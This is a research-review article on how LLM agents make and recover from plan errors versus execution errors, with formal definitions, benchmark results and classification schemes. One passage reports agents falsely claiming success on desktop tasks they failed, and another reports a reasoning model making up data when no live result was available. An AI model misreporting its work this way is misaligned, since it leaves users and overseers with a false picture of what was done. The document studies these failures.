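# Plan errors and execution errors in LLM agents, and how models with different reasoning styles recover from them

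## How LLM agents plan and act

An LLM agent is a large language model connected to tools or a computer screen so that it can act towards a goal as well as write text. It might query a database, edit a spreadsheet, repair a program or book a flight. These tasks take many steps, and agents fail at them in two broad ways. A plan error is a choice of a course of action that would miss the goal however well the agent carried it out, and an execution error is a mistake in carrying out a sound plan. Agents also correct some of their own mistakes before a run ends, which researchers call recovery. Whether an agent can recover depends partly on how it makes a plan and how much its model deliberates during the run.

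### The agent loop

Suppose a user gives an agent the goal of booking the cheapest nonstop flight from Seattle to Boston next Friday. A program around the model sends it this goal and an observation, such as a screenshot of an airline's home page. The model generates some reasoning (the departure field is empty, so fill that in first) and then an action, such as a click on that field. The browser performs the click, and the program sends back a screenshot of the changed page as the result. The model repeats this cycle, with the record of everything so far, until it reports that the task is done or reaches a limit on steps.

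Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the loop compactly. Let $g$ be the goal, $o_0$ the first observation, and $r_i$, $a_i$ and $o_i$ the reasoning, action and resulting observation at step $i$. After $t$ steps the record is

$$\tau_{\leq t} = (o_0, (r_1, a_1, o_1), \ldots, (r_t, a_t, o_t))$$

and the agent draws its next action from a distribution that depends on the goal and on that record: $a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\leq t})$. The symbol $\pi$, the agent's policy, covers any built-in routine for retrying or reflecting as well as the model. The record of the full run is the trajectory. A mistake stays in the trajectory, and so do the clues to it, which is why an agent can sometimes put things right without outside help.

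In one trajectory that Duan and colleagues collected, an agent was searching for a flight on Delta's website. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead of the site's departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA", the code for Seattle's airport, into the address bar. It recognized the problem at step 5 and reopened Delta's site at step 8 to resume the search. The agent was right to try to enter the departure airport, but it clicked in the wrong place and took five steps to get back to where it had been.

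The same loop runs in several kinds of test environment:

- Tool calling: the agent calls functions with arguments, for instance to look up facts in a database.
- Desktop: it works ordinary applications by mouse and keyboard, usually from screenshots.
- Web: it navigates sites, fills in forms and presses buttons.
- Terminal: it types commands, reads their output and edits files, often to repair software.
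- Game: it moves through a simulated world, such as the text-based household of ALFWorld, where it must find objects and put them somewhere.

### Where the plan is

The loop does not require a plan. An agent may write a plan before its first action, revise one at every step, or never state one, in which case an observer can only guess the plan from its actions.

The best-known design interleaves reasoning with action. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lets an agent write free-form text, called a thought, in addition to taking the actions its environment accepts. A thought doesn't change the environment, but it becomes part of the context from which the model generates its next move. The agent can use thoughts to break the goal into parts, pull a price out of a cluttered page, or adjust the plan when a flight is full. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, ReAct agents beat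 agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. In a hand-labelled sample of failed question-answering runs, 47% of the failures were reasoning errors, and one frequent pattern was a loop in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions.

The interleaving may not have produced the gain. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that the GPT models of the day did better on ALFWorld when the worked example gave its reasoning without interleaving it with the actions. Scores also stayed level or rose when the guidance text was weak or irrelevant. Those models are now old, but the result suggests that an agent's recorded thoughts may not steer its actions, and so may not reliably show its plan.

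Under plan-then-execute, the agent writes out the whole booking procedure, from opening the site to paying, before it touches anything. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, set this design against the step-by-step one. A step-by-step agent chooses each action from the query $q$ and everything that has happened since:

$$a_t \sim \pi(q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

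An agent that plans ahead generates the complete sequence from the query alone, $P \sim \pi(q)$. It calls the model again only when some step $k$ fails, and then it writes a new plan from the same kind of history, $P' \sim \pi(q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_k, o_k)$. Both agents have the same information at that point, but the one that plans ahead uses it only after a failure.

On questions that required several database or Wikipedia look-ups, Otani and colleagues found no statistical evidence that planning one step at a time was more accurate than making a full plan first, and it used two to three times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They suspect that full plans have seemed brittle partly because earlier studies allowed no replanning. They limit their claim to well-defined data tasks, which matters because their agents replan only when a call visibly fails. A flight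 search with the wrong date would return real flights for the wrong day without an error, so an agent that waits for a failure would carry on to the payment page.

Agents also have a reason to plan late on websites, because they may not know what a site offers until they have explored it. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), one round of replanning after exploration reduced perfect matches between plain-language plans and the human reference from 60.6% to 56.1%, but agents completed significantly more of the subgoals in the new plans. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), orders the designs by increasing uncertainty and number of possible actions. Plan-then-execute comes first, followed by interleaving, search over several candidate plans, and lookahead, in which the agent simulates the results of its actions.

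### Separate planners and executors

Some developers separate planning from execution. In *Plan-and-Act* (2025), a planner breaks a request into steps, and an executor turns each step into clicks and keystrokes. For a request to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project, the steps are to go to the contributors section, identify the top contributor and follow them. *C-World* (2026) uses the same model as both planner and actor. The planner draws up a graph of subgoals, checks the result of each step against it, and sends corrections when the actor departs from the plan or stops making progress.

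The actor can also prompt the planner to correct a plan. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), the actor's prompt instructs it to check a subgoal's premises against what it sees on the screen, and to ask the planner to reconsider if a premise looks false. In the flight example, an actor told to pick the nonstop option would report that Friday has no nonstop flights, whereas an actor that didn't check might click the first flight listed.

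An LLM agent may not follow the plan it writes. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write plans, then passed each plan to an ordinary ReAct executor run by the same model. They counted a run as faithful if it carried out the declared steps in order, even with extra actions in between. Depending on the model, 12% to 45% of runs were faithful on ALFWorld, the web benchmark Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. On WebArena, a set of working replica websites, 42% to 68% were. Longer plans were followed less often. On ALFWorld, the share of faithful runs fell from 37–50% for plans of four or five steps to 5–21% for plans of six or seven. These figures are rough because the automatic check agreed only modestly with human annotators, though the annotators agreed no better with each other.

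Oota and colleagues then built executors that enforce the structure of the plan. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ALFWorld, success rose from 48% to 92%. This slightly overstates the benefit of enforcing structure, because the executor that reached 92% also tries several candidate plans and keeps the most promising run. A hierarchical executor, which hands out subgoals one by one without extra runs, reached 84%. Most of the gain therefore came from how the agent carried out plans rather than from the extra runs.

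### Reasoning models, instruct models and effort

These designs all concern the program around the model, but the models differ too. Developers train instruct models to follow instructions, and these models start their answer or action immediately. Reasoning models are trained to generate deliberation first, in which they can break the problem down, try an approach and drop it. According to OpenAI's developer guide, this deliberation can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and recent models also deliberate between tool calls. OpenAI does not show users the raw text, so outsiders have to study these agents from trajectories that omit the deliberation.

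Many model families come in both versions. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of training for one such family, from the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3 Think learned from examples with long reasoning traces, then from pairs of better and worse answers, then by reinforcement learning, much of it on problems with checkable answers. Olmo 3 Instruct builds on the same base model, but its developers trained it for short, direct replies and function calling, for which they considered reasoning traces unnecessary.

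Comparing such a pair is an imperfect test of deliberation, because the two models can also differ in their training. Both Olmo variants went through the same first round of fine-tuning on reasoning traces, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the instruct model was then trained on about 2.2 million further examples, which included function calls and had the reasoning removed. If Olmo 3 Instruct fills in a form more accurately than Olmo 3 Think, the extra training on tool use could be the reason. The same study, which was about the variety of models' answers, made a more controlled comparison by keeping the Think model's weights and starting each reply with an empty reasoning block to suppress deliberation. Researchers more often compare released pairs. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) lists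 five pairs matched by family and size, all small by current standards.

In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, an early comparison, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) tested three ordinary models and five reasoning models under ReAct. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 94% on generating plans, compared with 20% for GPT-4o, but only 16% on choosing the right tool and giving it precise parameters, compared with 89% for GPT-4o. The researchers attributed DeepSeek-R1's low tool score to its habit of making up data when no live result was available. Not all the reasoning models used tools badly, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also running as a reasoning model, scored about 91% on plans and 86% on tools.

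The choice between the two types is going away in the newest commercial models. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* states that thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reject requests for no reasoning. Users instead choose a level of reasoning effort, typically from low to max. This setting affects tool calls as well as the length of deliberation. Anthropic's *Effort* describes it as a signal that affects every token the model produces, with fewer and terser tool calls at lower levels, and warns that Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search or a check in long agent prompts. Anthropic's older guide for Claude Opus 4.5 adds that the model tends to merge several operations into one call at low effort and may explain its plan before acting at high effort.

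This complicates experiments, because an agent that finishes a booking in fewer actions at low effort may have found a better route or may have skipped checking the date. Reasoning is also spread unevenly over a run. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the first request after a user's message typically contains most of the reasoning in a series of tool calls, and later requests that only process results can skip it, even at the highest effort levels. A model might therefore reason at length about how to book the flight but hardly at all about whether its last click worked.

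### How researchers score a run

For many tasks, a script checks the final state the agent left. In the flight example, it would check the airline's records for one seat from Seattle to Boston, on the right Friday, on the cheapest nonstop flight. Coding benchmarks run tests on the repaired program. When a script can't judge the result, a person or another model grades the run against a written list of criteria (a rubric).

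Rubrics can grade a plan as well as a result, but a high plan grade may not predict success. Oota and colleagues had a model rate plans from 0 to 3. On ALFWorld, the plans that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote for the ordinary ReAct executor averaged 2.84, and the agent completed 48% of the tasks. The correlation between a plan's grade and the task's success did not exceed 0.18 for any of the designs they rated. The agent may have carried out good plans badly, or the judging model may have missed flaws in the plans.

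An agent's results need to be scored separately because the agent can report success on a task it failed. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) tested a reasoning model and an instruct model on 309 desktop tasks. The reasoning model falsely reported success on 21.7% of the tasks, and the instruct model did so on 33.0%.

Even an accurate success score leaves out most of what happened during a run. An agent that books a flight without error gets the same full marks as one that types "SEA" into the address bar, notices the mistake, goes back and books the same flight. Duan and colleagues looked at 727 runs that contained at least one error. The agent completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where it repaired every error, 18.0% of those where it repaired only some, and 20.6% of those where it repaired none. Easy tasks may explain part of the gap between full repair and the rest, since they would make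 both repair and completion more likely.

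## What separates a plan error from an execution error

When an agent with a highly graded plan fails, someone has to decide whether the plan had a hidden flaw or the agent carried out a step incorrectly. Psychologists drew this distinction for human errors long before language models existed, and it applies fairly well to agents.

### Slips and mistakes

*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. According to James Reason's *Human Error* (1990), which built on this work, people make slips and lapses when they fail to carry out an adequate plan, and mistakes when the plan itself is inadequate. Suppose a meeting is on the sixth floor. A visitor who means to press 6 in the elevator but presses 5 has made a slip, and one who forgets to press anything has had a lapse. A visitor who thinks the meeting is on the fifth floor and presses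 5 as intended has made a mistake.

Slips are usually easier to notice. The visitor who slipped sees a 5 on the wall when expecting a 6. The mistaken visitor expects the 5 and needs some other evidence, such as an empty meeting room, to discover the problem. Similarly, an agent that compares a new screenshot with what it was trying to do will usually notice a slip more easily than a mistake.

### The counterfactual test

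An agent's plan contains an error if executing it perfectly would not have reached the goal. If perfect execution would have reached the goal but the run still went wrong, the agent made an execution error. The agent that typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar had a sound plan, because the search could have gone ahead if it had clicked the departure field correctly. An agent that planned to search for the wrong Friday would book the wrong flight even if it carried out every step correctly.

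A run can contain both kinds of error, so a grader has to check separately whether the plan was sound and whether each action matched it. If an agent plans to search for the wrong Friday and also types into the address bar by mistake, a grader who stops at the faulty plan will miss the second error. The two answers are independent, so an action that departs from a bad plan can even produce the right result, as when an agent whose plan names the wrong date accidentally clicks the right one.

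### A formal version

Jeong, Kim and Lee (2026), in *TAPE*, turn the two questions into probabilities. At each step $t$ the agent's reasoning chooses an action $\hat{a}_t$, and the model then generates an action $a_t$, which may differ. An action is viable in state $s_t$ if the agent still has some chance of reaching the goal after taking it:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{viable}}(s_t) = \{a : \exists K \geq 1,\ \Pr(R_g(s_{t+K}) = 1 \mid s_t, a) > 0\}$$

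Here $R_g$ equals 1 in a state that satisfies the goal $g$. A planning error is the choice of an action that isn't viable, and a sampling error is any departure from the chosen action:

$$\epsilon_p = \Pr(\hat{a}_t \notin \mathcal{A}_{\text{viable}}(s_t)), \qquad \epsilon_s = \Pr(a_t \neq \hat{a}_t)$$

Jeong and colleagues use Sokoban as their running example, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can never pull them. Deciding to push a box against a wall, where the agent can't get it back, is a planning error. If the agent decides on a safe push but then outputs a different move, it has made a sampling error. They trace sampling errors to randomness in how models generate text, sensitivity to prompt wording, and drift in output format.

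These definitions are narrower than the ordinary ones, since a choice is a planning error only if it would put the goal permanently out of reach. A single push can do that in Sokoban, but on an airline's website the agent can always search again. An agent that searches for the wrong Friday therefore makes no planning error in this sense until it pays for the ticket or runs out of steps, even though its plan was wrong from the start. This definition suits a paper about irrecoverable failure but works poorly in a study of recovery, because an agent that acts on such a choice can no longer recover.

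Sampling error is also narrower than execution error. An agent might decide to click the departure field, work out the wrong coordinates, and output exactly those coordinates. Its output matches its choice if the choice was the coordinates, but not if the choice was the field. This ambiguity doesn't arise in Sokoban because there are only a few possible moves.

### How the two errors compound

The formula for success over a whole task follows from the cases above. If the chosen action is viable, the agent stays on course unless a sampling error occurs and happens to break viability, which a proportion $\delta_b$ of such errors do. If the chosen action isn't viable, the agent survives only when a sampling error happens to replace it with a viable one, with probability $\delta_r$. The chance of getting through one step is then

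$$q = (1-\epsilon_p)(1-\epsilon_s\delta_b) + \epsilon_p\epsilon_s\delta_r$$

and an agent completes a task of at least $T$ steps with probability at most $q^T$. This assumes that the error rates stay constant and that errors at different steps are independent.

To illustrate the effect, Jeong and colleagues simulated a simplified Sokoban agent, with an exact search algorithm in place of the language model. At each step, the algorithm found the shortest solution and took its first move as the intended one. With probability 0.25, they replaced the intended move with a non-viable one, or with a random alternative when every move was viable. With probability 0.20, they left the intended move alone but changed the move the agent carried out. The agent could use at most two moves more than the shortest solution needed.

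Success fell quickly as the puzzles got longer. An agent that wrote out its plan in advance did better but remained vulnerable to planning errors. The formula shows why. If the plan still fits the situation with probability $\alpha$, and the agent then follows it with probability $p_{\text{follow}}$, the sampling error rate falls to $(1-\alpha p_{\text{follow}})\epsilon_s$, but the planning error rate doesn't change.

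Suppose, for illustration, that half of all stray moves are fatal and a tenth of them rescue a bad choice. At the simulation's error rates, an agent with both kinds of error would finish a ten-step puzzle about 2% of the time. With only planning errors it would finish 6% of the time, and with only sampling errors 35%. Planning errors appear far more damaging largely because of how the two are defined, since a planning error is fatal unless a stray move happens to rescue it, while a sampling error is fatal only some of the time.

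Sokoban also has an exact planner to compare with, so the researchers could measure both error rates in real agents. A ReAct agent made planning errors in 50.7% of states and sampling errors in 8.3%, and it solved 5% of the puzzles. An agent with a plan written in advance made planning errors in 47.7% of states and sampling errors in 4.7%, and it solved 17%. The researchers' own system, which uses a solver to choose among several plans and then forces the model to output the chosen action, made planning errors in 36.7% of states and no sampling errors, and it solved 46%.

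Those last figures don't fit the formula. If every step carried a 36.7% chance of a fatal choice, an agent should solve at most 25% of three-step puzzles, and a smaller share of longer ones. The errors must be concentrated in some puzzles, probably the harder ones. The formula is a reasonable guide to whether each error raises or lowers the success rate, but it shouldn't be used to predict how often an agent will finish a long task.

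### Cases that strain the test

Graders can't apply the counterfactual test without knowing the agent's plan, and many agents never state one. A grader can treat the reasoning just before an action as a local plan, but some developers hide that reasoning, and some models produce none. Without it, a grader can't tell whether an agent that clicked the wrong icon meant to click it or was aiming for another. Such an error should be labeled "undetermined", but annotators who must pick a category will tend to guess from the result.

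Even with a stated plan, whether a failure is a plan error or an execution error can depend on how specific the plan is. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs of desktop agents and labelled the cause of each. In one task, the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to create five events with invitees in HooliCalendar, a shared web calendar. It created them in the computer's own Calendar program instead, so nobody received an invitation. This was an execution error if the plan specified HooliCalendar, but a plan error if the plan said only "the calendar", because the agent then followed a plan that was too loose. Hu and colleagues count it as an execution error, the choice of a wrong interface element.

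A workable rule is to judge each action against the most specific intention that the agent recorded before taking it. This settles many cases of a wrong parameter. In another of the failed runs, EvoCUA-32B had to find a wage on the most recent tax return already filed. The page listed returns for 2024 and 2023, and EvoCUA-32B opened the one for 2023. This would be an execution error if its reasoning had named the 2024 return. If it took 2023 to be the latest year, the click matched its intention and the error was in the plan. A tool call containing the year 2023 has to be judged the same way, because a typing error and a false belief produce identical calls. Hu and colleagues classify the tax case as a planning error, specifically one of scope.

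Under this rule, the more narrowly the intention is defined, the more errors count as plan errors. For example, EvoCUA-32B once tried to type a command into a terminal, but the text never arrived. The agent misread the empty prompt, reasoned that the command was still running, and waited 96 times in a row until its budget ran out. This is a plan error if the intention was to wait, since the agent did wait but no command was running, and an execution error if the intention was to run the command. Both readings are reasonable, and Hu and colleagues avoid choosing between them by giving misperception its own category.

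Premature completion can also come from either a plan error or an execution error. Suppose an agent reports that it has booked a flight when it has only reserved a seat and not paid. Its plan may have had no payment step, which is a plan error. It may have planned to pay and skipped the step, which is an execution error of the kind Reason called a lapse. Or it may have misread the reservation page as a confirmation and stopped because it believed the flight was booked. The final report looks the same in all three cases, so a grader has to check earlier steps in the trajectory to tell them apart.

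Repeating a failed action can turn an execution error into a plan error. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to draft a post in a web form, but it made an execution error by typing while the form's text box was inactive, so the text went into Firefox's search bar. The next screenshot showed the empty form, and the agent typed the text again without clicking on the box. This was a plan error, because typing into an inactive box can't fill it, even if the typing is flawless. Retrying can still be a good plan, for example when a page failed to load because of a brief network fault. It is a plan error when the agent already has evidence that the same action will fail for the same reason.

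Finally, a sound plan can fail because the world changes after the agent makes it, so it makes sense to apply the test to the situation and the information at the time of the choice. Suppose a flight-search tool goes offline halfway through a run. Even perfect execution of the plan can no longer reach the goal, so under a literal reading of the test this would be a plan error, though the agent had no way of knowing. If the test is applied to the time of the choice, the agent makes no error until a call fails, and it makes a plan error if it keeps to the old plan after that.

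### Different labels for the same event

Studies of agent failures often separate planning from acting. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) groups the failures reported in 27 papers into six clusters, and separates errors in calling tools and setting their parameters from planning failures. But its other clusters, such as declining performance over long tasks, can include both kinds of error, and so can the categories used in individual studies.

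Hu and colleagues sort errors into planning, perception, execution and termination, with twelve finer types. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into reasoning, control flow (how the agent moves between steps and stops) and action. *GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers agents on tasks based on the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Besides perception and planning, it includes two categories for steering and timing, because the tasks require them. An agent makes a calibration error when it uses the wrong control or holds it for too long, and a regulation error when it fails to adjust as the situation changes.

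Applied to the same events, the published definitions give quite different labels:

| Event | Hu and colleagues | Bi and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types while the wrong field is active | Execution | Action | No close match |
| Acts on a misread screen | Perception | Reasoning | Perception |
| Keeps repeating an action that isn't working | Perception or termination | Control flow | Planning |
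| Stops before the task is finished | Termination | Control flow | No close match |
| Acts against its own stated reasoning | Usually execution | Action | Calibration, for a wrong control |
| Meets a tool failure it didn't cause | Outside the scheme | Action | No close match |

The clearest conflict is over how to classify repeated actions. Chen and colleagues count persistence with an ineffective strategy as a planning error once the agent has sustained evidence of no progress. Hu and colleagues put "ineffective action" under perception and runs that exhaust their budget under termination. The two studies' counts of planning errors therefore measure different things.

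Calibration and regulation errors also correspond only roughly to execution errors. In one of the game tasks, an agent has to ram a car and then brake in front of it to block its path. Agents often kept accelerating after the impact and lost contact. This could count as a regulation error whether the agent intended to brake but did so too late, which is an execution error, or never intended to brake, which is a plan error.

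The studies also differ in which error they label. Hu and colleagues label the earliest error that the agent never undid and without which the task was still solvable. Chen and colleagues label the first error that affects the task, even if the agent soon corrects it. Bi and colleagues label the failure whose later effects best explain the bad outcome. If an agent mistypes a name, corrects it, and later books the wrong date, Chen and colleagues would label the typing error, while the other two groups would label the wrong date.

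Most published figures on annotator agreement cover easier judgments than whether an error lies in the plan or its execution. Hu and colleagues had second annotators review a sample of runs from three models and reported Cohen's kappa values from 0.77 to 0.88, which are high on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These values measure agreement on whether a run completed its task. Graders could agree almost perfectly that a run failed and still disagree about whether the plan was at fault.

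Language models aren't a dependable substitute for annotators. Bi and colleagues built a test set by planting errors in successful runs, so they knew the right labels in advance. They report that GPT-5.1, the best of the models they prompted directly, reached only 18% accuracy on their attribution data. Their own system converts a run into a graph of steps, then checks for each type of failure separately. One check compares each action with the purpose stated just before it, which comes close to measuring TAPE's sampling error in ordinary trajectories. On the planted errors, the system's accuracy ranged from 28% to 54%. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025 and newer models may do better, but automatic counts of plan and execution errors from this period deserve some suspicion.

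### Declared plans as evidence

One way around these problems is to make the agent declare a plan and then check its actions against it. Oota and colleagues, who found that ordinary ReAct executors often fail to carry out declared steps in order, designed their study to separate the choice of a plan from its execution. The model chooses among four planning modes:

- Predefined: write a complete plan and follow it without changes.
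- Sequential: carry out one step, look at the result, and revise the remaining steps if necessary.
- Hierarchical: split the task into subgoals and hand them to separate workers.
- Search: write several plans, carry out each one, and let a judging model pick the most promising run.

They compared agents with no declared plan, agents that received their plan only as text, and agents whose plan went to an executor built for the chosen mode. They also forced every mode on every task, which let them see whether an agent had picked a weak mode or had failed to carry out a good one. These are the success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in percent:

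| Benchmark | No plan | Plan as text | Model chooses the mode | Best single mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 91.8 (search) |
| WebArena | 45.5 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 58.0 (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.7 (search) |

Writing a plan and passing it along as text made little difference, and scores were slightly lower on two of the benchmarks. Enforcing the plan nearly doubled success on ALFWorld but helped much less elsewhere. Because search gets several attempts, Oota and colleagues also gave the ReAct agent three attempts and the same judge. Search still scored 12 to 38 percentage points higher on ALFWorld, depending on the model.

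The models were poor at choosing a mode. Shuffling each model's choices among the tasks left success about the same, so the models were favoring certain modes in general rather than matching the mode to the task. Turning on deliberation didn't reliably help. It lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success on ALFWorld from 72.1% to 65.6%, though worked examples in the prompt raised success with or without deliberation. Better choices might not have gained much anyway, because three attempts with the hierarchical mode solved 96% of the ALFWorld tasks, about as many as a perfect choice of mode for every task.

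An agent can depart from its declared plan without making an execution error. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept to its declared steps in 27% of its ordinary ALFWorld runs but succeeded in 48%, so at least a fifth of the runs succeeded without following the plan. In some of those runs, the agent presumably abandoned a wrong plan for something better. The automatic check of whether the agent followed its plan may also have misjudged some runs. On a sample of 100, its kappa with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, and the annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.35. If people agree this weakly on whether an agent carried out explicit steps in order, they are unlikely to agree better on what an agent without a stated plan was trying to do.

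An agent can complete its plan and still fail the task. In the sequential mode, agents completed every declared step on every ALFWorld task but succeeded on only 55% to 66% of the tasks, depending on the model. If they carried out each step correctly, those failures were plan errors. In the hierarchical mode, plans were roughly three times as long, and agents completed the whole plan on only 30% to 41% of tasks but succeeded on 60% to 84%. Many of those plans evidently contained steps the task didn't need, so agents could succeed without completing them.

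## Which kind of error starts most failures

Execution errors can make an agent fail a long task even when it starts with a correct plan. When agents have to plan for themselves, however, the first error is more often in their reasoning or planning than in how they carry out an action. Some of the evidence comes from giving models a plan and measuring what still goes wrong, and the rest comes from letting agents work normally and looking for the step where each run first went wrong.

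### Execution with the plan supplied

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total is 57. The words serve as the plan because they fix what to look up and in what order, and the dictionary contains all the necessary knowledge, so any mistake is an execution error.

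The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them deliberate. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task requires no more knowledge at turn 15 than at turn 1.

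The models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only looked up numbers or only added them. Their accuracy fell slowly when they also had to keep a running total of given numbers, and faster when they had to look up the numbers as well. An agent that compares forty flights while keeping track of the cheapest one with a free checked bag faces a similar problem. Each comparison is easy, but one mistake in the record can lead to the wrong booking.

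Deliberation made a large difference. In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave the model many words in a single turn and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Longest list of words |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3, answering directly | 6 or fewer |

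These models date from 2025, and newer ones can probably handle longer lists. The difference between the two DeepSeek models will probably outlast the ranking, because a model that answers directly has nowhere to write intermediate totals. The test therefore measures whether a model has room to write out its work as well as how carefully it works. It doesn't cover errors in reading a screen or clicking buttons.

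### Errors that breed errors

When the words came one at a time, the models became less accurate as the run went on. The growing length of the history or the mistakes in it could explain this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

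The largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors. They made more mistakes as the researchers planted more errors in the history. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and another wrong total is a likely continuation of a record full of wrong totals.

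Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were an exception. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. Another possibility is that the models start fresh each turn because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the conversation history. Their reasoning traces didn't refer to earlier answers, which fits the second explanation.

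A model can ignore its old mistakes without repairing them. When told to recheck the total at every turn, the Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. The evidence for the exception also comes from a single model family doing sums. In a real task, an error usually changes something outside the model, so a wrong date stays in the booking form whether or not the agent's reasoning refers to it.

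Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks to look for a similar pattern. They estimate that it appeared in about 48% of failures on ALFWorld, 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. These estimates are loose and include cases where agents stuck to an inefficient plan or blamed the wrong cause for a failure, so they mix plan errors with execution errors.

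### Puzzles with the algorithm supplied

Some of the debate about execution began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to near zero at around eight or nine disks.

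To test whether the models failed because they couldn't find the method, the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. They got the same result with Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers on a line must swap sides.

Shojaee and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding them. Sinha and colleagues attribute the failures to execution, arguing that the models must have known the method because they made many correct moves before their first error. The two interpretations largely agree for the Tower of Hanoi, whose algorithm specifies every move. Checker Jumping is weaker evidence of execution errors because its pseudocode involves trying possible moves and backtracking from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search for the solution.

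Critics objected that the models had run out of room to write their answers. This is plausible for the largest puzzles, but the collapse began with much smaller ones. A 12-disk solution has 4,095 moves, and the prompt asked for the complete list in both the deliberation and the answer. At perhaps ten tokens a move, two such lists would exceed the models' 64,000-token limit. An eight-disk solution, however, has only 255 moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper.

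Random sampling doesn't explain this collapse, despite another objection that it gives a model many chances to make a mistake in a long list. With random sampling, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine disks, but it failed sooner, at eight, when randomness was turned off.

### Web tasks with a human plan

Real websites pose difficulties that sums and puzzles don't. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* tested three small, inexpensive models that were given accurate human plans for 104 tasks on live websites. The best, GPT-5 nano, completed every subgoal in 38.5% of the plans and succeeded on 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%.

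Many of the problems came from how the agents used the pages. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and when it tried to open an address directly, it failed to reach a page 32% of the time. One agent had to filter by a company's "Safety department" but clicked a button labeled "Safety", which opened a page about the company's safety practices. Another kept trying to choose an amusement park from a menu after the same selection had failed.

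Replacing GPT-5 nano's plans with human ones didn't remove the main limit on its performance. It did only slightly worse when it wrote its own plans in a formal planning language, so poor high-level plans can't account for most of its failures.

However, the experiment probably overstates the share of execution errors. The human plans averaged only three subgoals, while agents following them averaged about seven actions, so the agents still had to decide how to reach each subgoal. One plan for finding an amusement park's deals consisted only of going to the park's page and then to its ticket store. An agent that decides to look for the deals on another website makes a plan error, because it does what it intended. GPT-5 nano took about 17% of its actions outside the required site. The scores are also approximate, because a language model assigned them and its judgments differed from a manual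 check on 7 of 50 final results.

Which kind of error is more common depends partly on which part of the task is hard. In Sokoban, where moving is easy but one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, Jeong and colleagues' agents made far more planning errors than sampling errors. On websites, the plan can be as simple as opening two pages, but finding the right control is hard.

### First mistakes and later mistakes

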